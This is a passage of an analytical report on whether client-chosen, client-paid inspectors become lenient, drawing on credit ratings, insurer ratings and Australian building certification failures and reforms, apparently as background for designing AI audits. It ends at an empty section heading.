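Becker and Milbourn studied what happened to bond ratings when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare industries.

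Where Fitch gained more market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond prices less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

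Shopping for ratings probably wasn't the cause. Moody's and S&P rated almost every public corporate bond in the United States, even if the issuer refused to pay, so a company could add a higher rating from Fitch but could not avoid a low one from Moody's or S&P. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the agencies' expected profits, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations. This resembles McLennan and Park's model, in which auditors accept smaller bribes once competition has cut their fees.

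Another possibility is that Fitch grew fastest in industries where ratings were getting worse for some other reason. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's growth from its market share in 1995, before most of the growth happened. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) allowed for unobserved differences between industries and found no relationship between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings.

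Evidence from government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient. So it seems unsafe to treat the 2011 result as a general rule about competition.

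### When a new competitor is stricter

In at least one market, competition rewarded strictness. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) studied ratings of American property insurers, which tell customers how likely an insurer is to be able to pay claims. The agency A.M. Best had dominated this market for decades when S&P entered in the late 1980s. Insurers could buy a rating from either agency, both or neither.

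S&P, the new competitor, gave insurers lower ratings than A.M. Best did, whereas a competitor winning business by being lenient would have given higher ones. Of the yearly ratings of insurers that used both agencies, S&P's was lower in 38% of cases and higher in 4%. After allowing for the kinds of insurers that sought a second rating, Doherty and colleagues estimate that S&P was stricter by 0.43 of a grade.

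Insurers paid for this stricter rating because A.M. Best's grades were broad. A very safe insurer could get the same grade as one that only just qualified for it, so a good rating from a stricter agency set the safer insurer apart. From 1989 to 1998, the average insurer that S&P rated was 56% less likely to fail within a year than the average insurer that A.M. Best rated, although the two agencies' average ratings were similar. In 1992, A.M. Best split two of its important grades so that stronger insurers could stand out.

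The risk to customers seems to have mattered. Businesses that buy insurance often insist on a highly rated insurer because they could lose a lot of money if it failed. State funds protect households better than businesses, and insurers that sold mainly to households were less likely to seek an S&P rating. This supports Weil's argument that client-paid inspection works best when the client's customers are the ones at risk.

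The result has limits as a model for AI audits. Most insurers that went to S&P kept their A.M. Best rating, so S&P was selling an extra signal of quality. A developer that needs only one audit to satisfy the law has less reason to buy a stricter one. The insurance ratings market also went from one agency to two, whereas Fitch's growth gave the bond market a third strong agency. Doherty and colleagues suggest that this difference could help explain why their result differs from Becker and Milbourn's. S&P's customers also became more ordinary as its business grew, and by 2000 they were no longer clearly safer than A.M. Best's.

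A.M. Best depends on the insurers it rates, but it doesn't seem to have become lenient. Basten and Kartasheva (2025), in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, found that A.M. Best assessed insurers' exposure to natural disasters more strictly than American insurance regulators did.

### What is known about choice, payment and competition

No study changes each feature separately.

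| Study | Client choice | Client payment | Competitors | Checks on the inspector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues, pollution audits | Removed | Removed, with a higher fee | Not the focus | Back-checks added, then a bonus for accuracy | About 80% fewer false passes |
| Jiang and colleagues, bond ratings | Little change | Introduced | No change | No change | Higher ratings where S&P had more to gain |
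| Bennett and colleagues, car tests | Yes, except at garages that test only their owners' vehicles | Yes | Vary by location | No change | Slightly more passes |
| Becker and Milbourn, bond ratings | Limited | Yes | Fitch grows | No change | Higher and less accurate ratings |
| Bae and colleagues, bond ratings | Limited | Yes | Fitch grows | No change | No relationship with inflated ratings |
| Doherty and colleagues, insurer ratings | Yes | Yes | One agency becomes two | No change | Stricter new competitor |

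The Gujarat trial shows that auditors can be very lenient when clients choose and pay them, and that a package of reforms can remove most of that leniency, but it doesn't show that client choice is the cause. The New York study indirectly supports that explanation, because garages were more lenient toward the drivers who were more likely to leave. Choice is probably a bigger problem than payment, but nobody has measured the effect of choice alone.

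Rating agencies seem to have rated some bonds higher because the issuers were paying them. It is unclear whether this made the ratings worse, since they may also have become better at predicting defaults. This evidence is therefore weak support for reforms that change only who pays.

The effect of competition seems to depend on what clients want. Drivers mostly want to pass, and they passed slightly more often where there was more competition. Safe insurers wanted to distinguish themselves, and competition led to a stricter rating for them. A race to the bottom is therefore possible but not inevitable, and even in New York the measured effect of competition was small compared with the likely amount of leniency.

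#### A trial that could separate them

A better trial would pay all inspectors the same fee, high enough to cover careful work. Half the clients would choose their inspector and the other half would get one at random. In each half, a central pool would pay for half the inspections and the clients would pay for the rest. Researchers would then back-check a random sample from all four groups without warning the inspectors. To test oversight as well, they could tell some inspectors that they would lose money or their license if the results were bad.

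The trial would not have to be enormous. Suppose inspectors falsely pass 29% of jobs when clients choose them, as with the Gujarat readings, and 19% when someone else does. Researchers would need about 280 back-checked jobs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could use the same 560 jobs to test whether payment has an effect of that size. Testing whether payment matters only when clients also choose would take about four times as many jobs. In practice, all of these samples would have to be larger, because jobs done by the same inspector tend to have similar results.

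The effect of competition is harder to test, because researchers would have to vary the number of licensed inspectors across whole cities or regions and then follow those places for several years to see whether leniency grows. Researchers would also have to report any dangerous faults they found, so inspectors would soon learn that someone was checking their work.

There are far too few leading AI developers for a trial like this. It would work much better in building inspection, because a large city has thousands of jobs a year and a back-checker can often revisit a site before the builders cover up the work.

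## Did client-chosen certifiers cause Australia's building failures?

Australian states opened building approval to private certifiers in the 1990s. Over the next two decades, many new apartment buildings turned out to have serious defects. Critics blame letting clients choose their certifiers, but other parts of the building industry were changing too.

### How private certification began

Michael Lambert, who reviewed building regulation for the government of New South Wales (NSW) in 2015, describes an older system in his *Submission to the Legislative Council Public Accountability Committee* (2019). The architect appointed engineers and a clerk of works, who inspected the site regularly. In the 1980s, design-and-construct contracts replaced this system. The builder took charge of both design and construction, and the architects and engineers worked for the builder. One check on builders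 had therefore weakened before any private certifier approved a building.

Private certification followed a model law from 1991. Under the model, an owner could hire a private certifier for every approval a building needed or go through the council as before (Shergold and Weir 2018, *Building Confidence*). Victoria passed its version in 1993, and NSW and Queensland allowed private certifiers in 1998. Supporters hoped competition would make approvals faster and cheaper.

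The model law required certifiers to have minimum qualifications and insurance against negligence claims. It also introduced proportionate liability, under which each party at fault pays only its own share of a loss. This probably made certifiers easier to insure, because an owner could no longer collect the whole loss from whichever party had insurance. But it also reduced the damages a careless certifier could owe.

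Four of the eight states and territories, including the three with the most building work, adopted the full model, in which the council did little more than file the documents if an owner hired a private certifier. The other four gave councils a larger role but let them rely on a private certifier's findings. By 2018, private certifiers took part in the vast majority of approvals nationwide, and most councils had lost much of their capacity to do the work themselves.

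In NSW, the property owner appoints the certifier by written contract and can choose the council or a private certifier, according to the NSW Government's *Inquiry into the regulation of building standards, building quality and building disputes* (2019). During construction of an apartment tower, the owner is usually the property developer. Many buyers sign contracts before the tower is built and have no right to oversee the work. Shergold and Weir add that the builder or designer influences the choice of certifier even when the owner makes the appointment.

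### What *Building Confidence* found

After the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017, Australia's building ministers commissioned *Building Confidence* from Peter Shergold, who had run the prime minister's department, and Bronwyn Weir, a lawyer who had advised governments, councils and certifiers on building regulation. They held 55 meetings with ministers, regulators and industry bodies and read submissions and earlier reviews, but they did not recheck a sample of buildings. Their report is therefore good evidence of how the system worked but much weaker evidence of how often certifiers passed bad work.

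Shergold and Weir found conflicts of interest in every state and territory, because private certifiers depend for their income on the designers, owners and builders whose work they judge. They think private certification will always carry a significant potential for conflict, though they accept that public officials can also do poor work.

Most regulators told Shergold and Weir that they did not proactively audit private certifiers or had started only in the previous three or four years. When they did audit, they mostly checked paperwork. Licensing bodies in only two jurisdictions had suspended or canceled a private certifier's registration. This is some of the most credible evidence in Shergold and Weir's report, because regulators had little reason to exaggerate their own inactivity.

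The rules on inspections were also weak. Some jurisdictions required very few, and none for certain types of building. Many let the certifier decide which inspections to do on apartment blocks and other large buildings. Shergold and Weir heard that in some places builders or unqualified council officers did the inspections and sent photographs to the certifier. They also warn that a single visit can miss a lot.

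Shergold and Weir heard repeatedly that many private certifiers avoided enforcing the rules against clients, though they found it hard to judge how common this was. The property insurer FM Global described a reluctance to start "biting the hand that feeds you". The certifiers' professional body wanted a legal process for ending a certifier's appointment, to stop owners and property developers from trying to "corrupt the assessment system".

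This testimony shows that people in the industry thought leniency was a problem, but not that lenient certifiers won work or that strict ones lost it. Certifiers also had another reason not to report builders. Some said that when they referred a problem to the council or the state, officials ignored it or examined the certifier's own conduct instead. Certifiers who expect that response may stay quiet even if no client can dismiss them.

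Shergold and Weir "tend to agree" that private certification made many of the industry's problems worse. But they also blame the lack of oversight and, above all, poor cooperation between certifiers and governments. None of their 24 recommendations would require states to stop clients from choosing certifiers. One would stop a client from dismissing a certifier unless a regulator approved or the client followed a set process. This would protect strict certifiers during a job, but the client could still hire someone else for the next one.

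Few of these findings were new. Lambert counted 16 reports on NSW building regulation in the 20 years before his own, and his review and *Building Confidence* brought the total to 18. He says his review had already covered all but one of Shergold and Weir's recommendations. The reports show how long governments had known about the problems, but they are not 18 independent pieces of evidence, because later reviewers read the earlier ones.

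Lambert blames certifiers less than many critics do. He thinks most of them work conscientiously, and he mainly faults the state for not holding builders, designers and engineers to account. He considers NSW's building regulation the worst of any major Australian state.

### The Lacrosse fire

Early on November 25, 2014, a cigarette started a fire on an eighth-floor balcony of the Lacrosse tower in Melbourne. When firefighters arrived six minutes after the alarm, the flames had climbed to level 14. Six minutes later, the fire reached the roof, above level 21. About 400 people escaped unhurt. The fire had spread through the wall cladding, made of panels with two thin aluminum sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily.

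The apartment owners claimed at least A$12.8 million, nearly half of it for replacing cladding that broke the building code and for related costs. In *Owners Corporation No.1 of PS613436T v L.U. Simon Builders Pty Ltd* (2019), the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal (VCAT) held the builder liable for breaking its guarantees that the materials were suitable and legal. It did not find that the builder had been careless in installing the panels. The builder could then recover most of the money from the professionals who had been careless.

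| Party | Share of liability, 2019 | Share after the 2021 appeal | Main failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engineer | 39% | 42% | Knew that such panels broke the code but warned nobody |
| Building surveyor | 33% | 30% | Approved the panels after misreading the code |
| Architect | 25% | 25% | Specified unsuitable panels and did not correct the design |
| Smoker | 3% | 3% | Did not fully put out the cigarette |

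The building surveyor was a private firm, Gardner Group. The property developer hired it in 2007, signed a formal contract in early 2010 and transferred that contract to the builder a few months later. The builder was then the client of the firm that approved its work.

The contract also gave Gardner Group two conflicting roles. The firm had to decide whether the building met the code, but also take part in the design and review "cost saving initiatives". A certifier who has helped a client save money on a design may find it hard to reject the result. Shergold and Weir want to ban certifiers from helping design buildings they will later approve.

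Even so, VCAT attributed the approval to a mistake, not a favor. The code required the outside walls of a tall building to be non-combustible, but it allowed layered materials if each layer was non-combustible and each film of glue was at most 1 millimeter thick. Gardner Group's surveyor counted the aluminum sheets as the layers and ignored the 3 millimeters of polyethylene between them. The judge thought this made no sense, because a code that strictly limits the thickness of glue would hardly allow a much thicker layer of plastic.

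The surveyor probably believed that the panels were legal. Three surveyors testified in support of Gardner Group's reading of the code. The judge accepted that a significant number of respected surveyors shared that reading, but found it too unreasonable to excuse the firm. Stephen Kip, a surveyor and fire engineer, testified that he and at least half a dozen colleagues had never read the code that way, so the VBA, Victoria's building regulator, went too far when it described the ruling as a finding that "everybody had misinterpreted" the code.

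Client choice can help spread a mistake even when everyone who makes it is sincere. If surveyors who rejected the panels lost work to surveyors who accepted them, the convenient reading would spread through the market. A good test is whether builders avoided Kip and his colleagues because they rejected the panels. If so, competition helped to spread the mistake. VCAT had no reason to investigate this, because the owners only had to prove carelessness.

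Low fees are a less convincing explanation for what went wrong at Lacrosse. Gardner Group charged A$80,152 before tax, which is not much for a 21-story tower, but a phone call to the fire engineer would have cost it almost nothing. VCAT thought that a simple inquiry could have cleared up the question, and all the fire engineers in the case agreed that the panels did not meet the code's standard requirements.

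The Court of Appeal rejected all but one of the professionals' grounds for appeal in 2021. Barry Nilsson's *Court of Appeal reapportions liability for Lacrosse apartment tower fire* (2021) explains that the shares of liability changed slightly because the court decided that one of Gardner Group's failures had made no difference. Gardner Group had not queried an incomplete description of the cladding in the fire engineer's report, but the court found that the fire engineer already knew about the problem and probably would not have raised it even if asked.

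The percentages divide legal responsibility for one fire. They do not measure how much of the failure happened because a client chose the surveyor.

The case also shows why liability may not deter carelessness much. If the owners recovered everything they claimed, Gardner Group's 30% share would be about A$3.8 million, almost 50 times its fee. But Gardner Group argued that such panels had been on Australian high-rises for 40 years without incident. If one wrong approval in 1,000 led to a payout of this size, the expected cost of each would be about A$3,800, less than 5% of the fee. Insurance would reduce the certifier's own cost further.

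### Opal Tower

On Christmas Eve 2018, residents of the new 36-story Opal Tower in Sydney heard a loud bang. Inspectors found cracks in a load-bearing wall panel on level 10 and later more damage on level 4. Residents had to leave, were allowed back and had to leave again on December 27. According to SBS's *'Cracked' Opal Tower caused by design, construction flaws*, about 221 of the 392 apartments were still empty when the final engineering report came out in February 2019.

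The state government asked three engineering professors to investigate. Their *Opal Tower Investigation Final Report* (Carter, Hoffman and Foster, 2019) traces the damage to the short concrete beams that held up the wall panels. In several places, the beams were too weak to meet the code. After the initial design, someone decided to fill only part of the joints between beams and panels with grout, which put much more stress on the beams. Construction mistakes then probably triggered the worst damage. On level 10, for example, the builders had put an electrical conduit and reinforcing steel too close to the concrete's surface, and a beam on level 4 contained weaker concrete than similar beams elsewhere.

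The professors do not include the certifier among the causes. They recommend that an independent registered engineer check the structural design and any later changes to critical parts, and that a registered engineer inspect major projects at critical stages. These recommendations suggest that the approval process lacked both checks. The professors also recommend an online database where buyers can see who certified what.

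A stricter certifier might not have caught the weak beams. Shergold and Weir explain that certifiers are not experts in every part of a building and often accept an engineer's own assurance that a design is sound. Most jurisdictions legally protect certifiers who rely on such assurances in good faith. Only one jurisdiction required an independent expert to review any part of a design. Lambert adds that in NSW, engineers and other specialists rarely issued the legally binding certificates that the law allowed, so certifiers had to make technical judgments they weren't qualified to make.

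A council inspector would have had the same problem. Opal Tower is therefore good evidence for independent engineering checks but little evidence about the effect of letting clients choose their certifiers.

### Mascot Towers

In June 2019, residents had to leave Mascot Towers, a block of 132 apartments in Sydney, after cracks appeared in its supporting structure. The building was about ten years old, so the owners could no longer claim under the statutory warranty on new homes. Later estimates put the cost of repairs above A$50 million.

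The cause is disputed. Owners blamed construction on a neighboring site, but engineers also found problems in the original building. If digging next door caused the damage, no certifier could have caught it ten years earlier. If the structure was faulty from the start, a certifier or engineer might have missed something, but that alone would not show that the certifier was lenient.

Buyers of newer high-rises in NSW had some extra protection because the builder had to deposit 2% of the building cost for 24 months to pay for defects. Lambert considers both the amount and the period inadequate, and the deposit would not have helped with cracks that appeared after ten years.

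### How common were defects?

Three tall buildings cannot show how the whole system performed. Surveys suggest that defects were common, but most of the surveys did not use random samples.

Easthope, Randolph and Judd surveyed apartment owners in NSW for *Governing the Compact City* (2012). Of these owners, 72% had known of at least one defect in their building at some point, rising to 85% in buildings completed since 2000. The higher rate could mean that building standards fell after private certification began, but newer buildings were also taller and more complex, and owners in older buildings may have forgotten defects fixed years earlier.

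*An Examination of Building Defects in Residential Multi-owned Properties* (Johnston and Reid, 2019) counted more than 3,200 defects in inspection reports on 212 buildings in three states. About 97% of the NSW buildings had defects in several places, compared with 74% in Victoria and 71% in Queensland. Owners usually order such a report because they already suspect a problem, so these figures are too high for buildings in general.

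Clients could choose private certifiers in all three states, so if the difference between the states is real, something else must explain it. Lambert's view that NSW had the weakest regulation is consistent with the difference. But owners in NSW may have ordered reports for different reasons than owners in the other states.

A 2021 survey by the NSW Building Commissioner and the Strata Community Association, which represents apartment managers, found serious defects in 39% of recently completed apartment buildings. Leaks were the most common problem. But if managers of buildings with serious defects were twice as likely as other managers to take part, the true share would be about 24%.

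#### What defects cost

The Centre for International Economics, a consultancy, estimated in 2021 that building defects cost Australia about A$2.5 billion a year. Lambert cites an analysis that put the benefits of his proposed reforms to NSW at more than A$12 billion over time, or 6.4 times their cost. That estimate covers his whole package, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit would come from making certifiers more independent.

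Lambert also points to the insurance scheme for smaller homes in NSW. In 2018 it collected A$84 million in premiums and paid out A$204 million in claims. He takes this as a sign that so many defects make the scheme unsustainable. But the insurance also pays when a builder goes bankrupt or dies before finishing a house, so the payouts do not measure defects alone. The scheme also excludes buildings of four or more stories, including all three towers above.

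#### Private and council certifiers

The best test would compare random samples of similar buildings, one certified privately and the other by councils. No Australian audit seems to have done this.

The Victorian Auditor-General's *Compliance with Building Permits* (2011) reported that 96% of the permits examined did not meet minimum building and safety standards. But the auditors worked largely from permit files, so a sound building could count as a failure because a document was missing, and defects could go unnoticed if the paperwork was in order. The 96% figure also does not separate private certifiers from council ones.

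A simple comparison of defect rates would be misleading too. Suppose 40% of towers and 10% of houses have serious defects no matter who certifies them. Suppose also that towers make up 80% of private certifiers' work and 20% of councils' work, and houses make up the rest. Then 34% of the buildings private certifiers certify will have serious defects, compared with 16% of those councils certify, even though private certifiers are no more lenient.

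In *Smart Privatization* (2010) and other work, the political scientist Jeroen van der Heijden compared private building control in Australia and Canada. He studied how the systems worked, largely through interviews, and did not re-inspect buildings. He found that private inspectors could bring speed and specialist knowledge, but that accountability could suffer. He favored systems in which public and private inspectors complement each other over those in which they compete for the same work.

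In Vancouver, specially trained architects and engineers check that a project meets the code, but the city still issues the permits. In much of Australia, by contrast, a council did almost nothing on a project once the client had hired a private certifier. This may have done lasting harm, because councils that lost work also lost the staff who could have spotted a private certifier's mistakes. Van der Heijden's research therefore suggests that it matters how work is divided between public and private inspectors, but it cannot show how many defects either group missed.

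### Which explanation fits best?

Certifiers could plausibly have been lenient to win work, because they depended on repeat business, clients could choose among them, and regulators seldom checked. Australia's building code lets designers depart from its standard methods if they can show that a building will still perform well enough. Enright Consulting told Shergold and Weir of many cases in which fire engineers wrote these justifications in the last days before people were due to move in, after someone had discovered a problem. A certifier would have been under heavy pressure to accept them. But this is one consultant's account, and no study has tracked what happened to certifiers who refused.

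A lack of required inspections and expert checks explains the defects at Opal Tower better than lenient certifiers do. It could also explain many leaks, because tiles soon cover bad waterproofing. However, more inspections would not have helped at Lacrosse, where the surveyor approved the dangerous panels on paper.

Certifiers' unclear role is a particular problem in NSW. A certifier's final approval there meant the building was "not inconsistent" with its plans and suitable to occupy. Lambert complains that the law did not clearly require the finished building to meet the code. He also thinks the job covers too many technical fields for any certifier to do it properly on a complex building. The effects of unclear duties are hard to separate from those of leniency, because vague duties confuse honest certifiers and give lenient ones an excuse.

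Of the possible causes, low fees have the least direct evidence. They may have led some certifiers to rush, but neither *Building Confidence* nor Lambert's submission shows that cheaper certifiers missed more defects.

The lack of oversight by regulators is the best-documented problem, and regulators admitted much of it. It also allowed the other problems to continue. An active regulator could have found certifiers who were lenient, careless or confused, and might have noticed before the fire that the profession was misreading the cladding rules. The evidence from Australia therefore suggests that weak oversight and missing technical checks were major causes. Client choice probably made things worse, as Shergold and Weir believed, but nobody knows by how much.

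There is even less evidence of a race to the bottom, because nobody tracked how lenient certifiers were or which clients switched between them. Apartment building also boomed, from about 30,000 high-rise apartments in 2007 to almost 90,000 in 2015, which could explain part of any decline in building quality.

#### Data that could settle the question

Many of the records needed to test these explanations probably exist, but they are scattered among councils, insurers and private firms.

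| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Leniency to win work | Clients switch certifiers after a refusal, and their next buildings have more defects |
| Too few inspections | Defects fall where the law requires more visits, whoever chose the certifier |
| Unclear role | Defects fall after the law spells out certifiers' duties, for council and private certifiers alike |
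| Low fees | Similar buildings have more defects when the certifier charges less |
| Absent regulators | Defects fall after random audits begin, even though clients still choose |

The switching test is the most important one for client choice, but it needs care, because a builder who is often refused may just build badly. Researchers could compare the same builder's work before and after a switch. They could also study builders whose certifier retired, since those builders had to switch whether or not they wanted someone more lenient. Shergold and Weir report that the average certifier is over 50, so there should be many retirements to study.

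If 30% of buildings normally have serious defects and 40% do after a client leaves a strict certifier, researchers would need about 350 buildings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Shergold and Weir recommended that each state set up a central database with the name of every building's certifier, the inspection records and any enforcement action. Researchers could link these records to later defects and repair claims. They would also need to know when and why clients replaced certifiers, which the proposal doesn't include.

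## What Australian states changed, and whether it worked

After the Lacrosse fire and the evacuation of Opal Tower, Australian states tightened their rules for certifiers and gave regulators new powers. But clients in New South Wales (NSW) and Victoria still choose and pay their certifiers, so the conflict of interest remains. The reforms are therefore a test of whether closer oversight can fix private certification without removing that conflict.

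### The proposal to assign certifiers

NSW consulted the public on whether to adopt independent assignment. A state review had already found an "inherent conflict" between a certifier's role as a regulator and its need to win work, according to The Fifth Estate's *NSW to take action on building certification failure*. The review's "most radical" option was to let only councils certify buildings, as New Zealand had done in 2004 after its leaky-homes crisis, but the review described this as unrealistic in the short term. Another option was to stop owners, property developers and builders from appointing certifiers.

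The responsible minister, Matt Kean, called it "ridiculous that developers can choose their own certifiers" (EAC, *Conflicts of interest between building certifiers and developers will be stamped out*, 2018). His government proposed three ways to appoint certifiers to larger buildings, including a lottery among eligible certifiers and a "cab rank" that assigns jobs in the order of a list. The change would have covered buildings with more than three stories, over 2,000 square meters of floor space and a value above A$5 million (MBC Group, *Regulating the independence of building certifiers*).

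Apartment owners suffer most from lenient certifiers, but OCN, a group that represents them, opposed all three options. Its *Improving Certifier Independence* (2018) blames defects on deregulation, poor training, weak supervision and a lack of accountability. It argues that the options would not improve the system and could endanger the benefits of an established private industry. OCN preferred to give the regulator's new powers a chance, provided the regulator had enough support and prosecuted offenders.

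The Labor opposition went further than the government. Under the policy in NSW Labor's *Election Costing Request Form* (2018), anyone using a private certifier would get one at random from the state register. An official costing, NSW Parliament's *Randomise certifier selection*, estimated the cost at A$0.9 million over the budget period. That is very little for the government, though the costing did not include any extra checks on certifiers' work.

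Labor lost the 2019 election, and the government never adopted any of its own three options, for reasons that are unclear. Labor did not revive its policy when it came to power in 2023, and its 2026 building law still lets applicants name their certifier. Because neither party tried independent assignment, there is no Australian evidence on whether it would have worked.

### What New South Wales did instead

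The state's first major reform was the Building and Development Certifiers Act 2018, which took effect in 2020. It clarified what counts as a conflict of interest and banned builders from unduly influencing a homeowner's choice of certifier, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Builders also had to explain the certifier's role to homeowners before signing a contract.

These rules help a family building a house, because the builder and the client are different people. They do much less for apartment buyers, because the property developer still chooses the certifier. The state politician Alex Greenwich welcomed the tighter rules but warned that certifiers would always feel pressure to approve work while builders and property developers hired and paid them, and he supported a rotation system (Greenwich, in *Building and Development Certifiers Bill 2018*).

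Two laws passed in 2020 put pressure on others in the building industry. Under the Design and Building Practitioners Act, registered designers and engineers must declare that their designs for critical parts of an apartment building, including the structure, waterproofing and fire safety systems, meet the building code. The builder must then declare that the finished building complies. The act also gives owners a clearer right to sue anyone whose careless construction work causes defects.

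This partly addresses Lambert's complaint that certifiers had to judge technical matters beyond their skills. But an engineer who declares a design safe is still vouching for their own work. The Opal Tower investigators wanted a second, independent engineer to check the design.

The other law, the Residential Apartment Buildings (Compliance and Enforcement Powers) Act, lets the state overrule a certifier. A property developer must notify the regulator at least six months before it expects to finish an apartment building. State inspectors can then visit, order repairs and forbid the certifier to approve the building for occupation. Buyers usually pay most of the price when the building is finished, so a blocked approval can cost the developer far more than a fine.

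This power could also reduce leniency indirectly, because a property developer gains less from a lenient certifier if a state inspector may find the faults the certifier overlooked.

In December 2023, the state moved this work into a dedicated regulator, Building Commission NSW. It opened with A$24 million (Robinson, 2023, *Building Commission NSW opens to ensure compliant new housing*). The 2025–26 budget gave it A$145.1 million, and it employs more than 450 people, including inspectors, investigators and lawyers (NSW Government, *Building Commission NSW here to stay with $145 million funding*).

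#### The 2026 law

In August 2026, the NSW parliament passed the Building (Approvals and Practitioners) Act, which will replace the 2018 certifiers act and the 2020 act on designers and builders. The new act keeps many of their main requirements. The power to stop people from moving into defective apartment buildings remains in a separate act.

The building minister, Anoulack Chanthivong (2026), told parliament in May that the law would replace a "largely subjective" test for certifiers' conflicts of interest with a clear list of factors. The maximum fine for a conflict will rise from A$33,000 to A$1.1 million. A certifier who acts with bias could go to prison for up to two years. In June, Chanthivong added that the law would automatically suspend repeat offenders.

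Larger fines only deter certifiers who expect to be caught. If one conflict in 100 led to the maximum fine, the expected fine would rise from A$330 to A$11,000, still far less than the A$80,152 that the building surveyor charged for Lacrosse. If one in ten did, the expected fine would be A$110,000. A certifier's ordinary fee presumably doesn't count as a conflict, since otherwise every private certifier would have one. The new fines therefore probably won't stop certifiers from being lenient in the hope of more work, which is the most common reason for leniency.

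As Lambert wanted, a certifier's final approval will have to show that the finished building meets the code. But the certifier may rely on declarations from engineers and other specialists after taking reasonable steps to check that the declarations are genuine.

Master Builders NSW's *NSW building law reforms* notes that most of the law has no start date and that consultation on the detailed regulations should run through 2026 and 2027. The law therefore can't yet explain any change in building quality.

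| NSW law | Main change | Who feels the most pressure | Does the client still choose the certifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifiers act, 2018 | Stricter conflict rules, no undue influence by builders | Certifiers | Yes |
| Designers and builders act, 2020 | Declarations that work meets the code, duty of care to owners | Engineers, designers and builders | Yes |
| Apartment buildings act, 2020 | State inspections, repair orders, power to block occupation | Property developers | Yes |
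| Approvals act, 2026 (mostly not in force) | Clearer duties, fines of up to A$1.1 million | Certifiers | Yes |

### How Victoria's regulator failed

Since 2016, Victoria has barred builders from appointing the building surveyor on a homeowner's behalf. The Victorian Building Authority (VBA) registered surveyors, builders and plumbers. It could fine, suspend or deregister them, but it rarely used these powers.

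In 2024, the VBA's new head commissioned an outside review of seven long-running complaints from owners. For their report, *Victorian Building Authority*, Weir and Hall (2024) examined around 12,000 documents and met the owners. Bronwyn Weir had already co-written *Building Confidence*, so the review was not a completely fresh look at the system.

Some surveyors in these cases failed to oversee compulsory inspections or to visit promptly when owners complained. One approved a block of 33 apartments for occupation although it had serious and obvious defects, including a staircase with no handrail, where a visitor later fell and was badly hurt. Another issued a permit for a small first stage of work, worth A$15,990, so that a builder with an A$1.6 million contract could start without the required insurance.

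On several sites, the surveyor took no enforcement action against the builder over serious faults, then ordered the owners to fix them once the builder had left. Lack of skill does not easily explain this, because the surveyor eventually identified the faults. It looks like leniency toward builders, who could bring the surveyor more work, whereas most homeowners build only once. But Weir and Hall did not interview the surveyors, who might have had other explanations.

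#### From complaint to punishment

The VBA could have caught these surveyors at several points, but it often failed at the first. In most of the seven cases, it did not inspect the site to assess the work. Staff told some owners to pay for their own expert reports, and one internal explanation was that "we are not an inspection service". After a year, the VBA told the owners in the case of the 33 apartments that their complaint was unsubstantiated, although it had not visited the site. Six months later, the council issued an emergency order because a balcony was close to collapse.

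When the VBA did investigate, it usually looked only at the people and problems the owner had named. An owner who complained about a leaking wall might not know that the surveyor should have inspected it before the builder covered it up. The VBA also kept cladding cases separate from other defects. In one case, a building needed about A$3 million of repairs, but the VBA took action against the builder only over the cladding.

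At one stage, 400 complaints were waiting for an investigator, and another 300 had been investigated but were awaiting a decision on discipline. Managers took more than 18 months to clear the backlog, partly by closing files or issuing cautions without a technical inspection. In most of the seven cases, three to four years passed between the complaint and disciplinary action. Some of the people under investigation did more substandard work on other sites in the meantime.

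For at least five years, the VBA had also rarely prosecuted registered practitioners, because it spent its prosecution budget on unregistered builders. Some penalties were small compared with the damage. One plumber paid a fine of A$7,269.60 for work that the owner's experts said would cost more than A$600,000 to repair. Surveyors could face heavier penalties, and the one who approved the 33 apartments lost his registration.

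A lack of money doesn't fully explain these failures. In 2018, the government told the VBA to run a statewide cladding audit and to inspect work under 10% of the roughly 100,000 building permits issued each year, and it funded both tasks. But the VBA already had a backlog, poor computer systems and high turnover among senior managers. Staff concentrated on closing complaints.

The seven cases don't show how often surveyors were lenient, because the VBA chose them for their complexity and the distress they had caused. The findings about backlogs and prosecutions are stronger, since they came from the VBA's own staff and describe the whole organization.

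Weir and Hall warn that if regulators do not hold practitioners to account, "there will be a race to the bottom", because careless firms will undercut careful ones. They don't test this by tracking which surveyors won or lost work, but their evidence shows why a license may not deter leniency. Under the earlier condition for when honesty pays, the chance of exposure matters only if it leads to a penalty. A surveyor whose faults are obvious to the owner has little to fear if the regulator won't visit the site.

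#### Repairs and a new regulator

While the VBA struggled, the state paid to fix unsafe cladding, one of the worst results of past approvals. By September 2024, its A$600 million program had funded repairs to more than 430 privately owned apartment buildings, according to Cladding Safety Victoria's *Non-cladding building defects* (2024). The program makes these buildings safer but puts little pressure on surveyors, because the public pays first. The state can try to recover its money. In one of Weir and Hall's cases, a court ordered a building company's director to pay the state A$1.4 million, though he appealed.

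Brennan, Metcalfe and colleagues report that Victoria announced the VBA's abolition when it published the review. The Building and Plumbing Commission replaced the VBA in 2025 and took over the state's dispute service and home-building insurance. The commission has wider powers to make builders fix defects, including after people have moved in, whereas the VBA could not order a builder back once the work was complete.

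Putting insurance and regulation in one body gives the regulator a financial reason to catch lax surveyors, because it may have to pay for the defects they miss. But it could also tempt the regulator to find fewer defects when owners make claims. The commission is too new for anyone to judge which effect is stronger, and its powers are still changing. In August 2026, the Victorian Legislative Council's *Consumer Legislation Amendment Bill 2026* (2026) included further changes to the bonds that property developers must provide against defects.

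### Other states and territories

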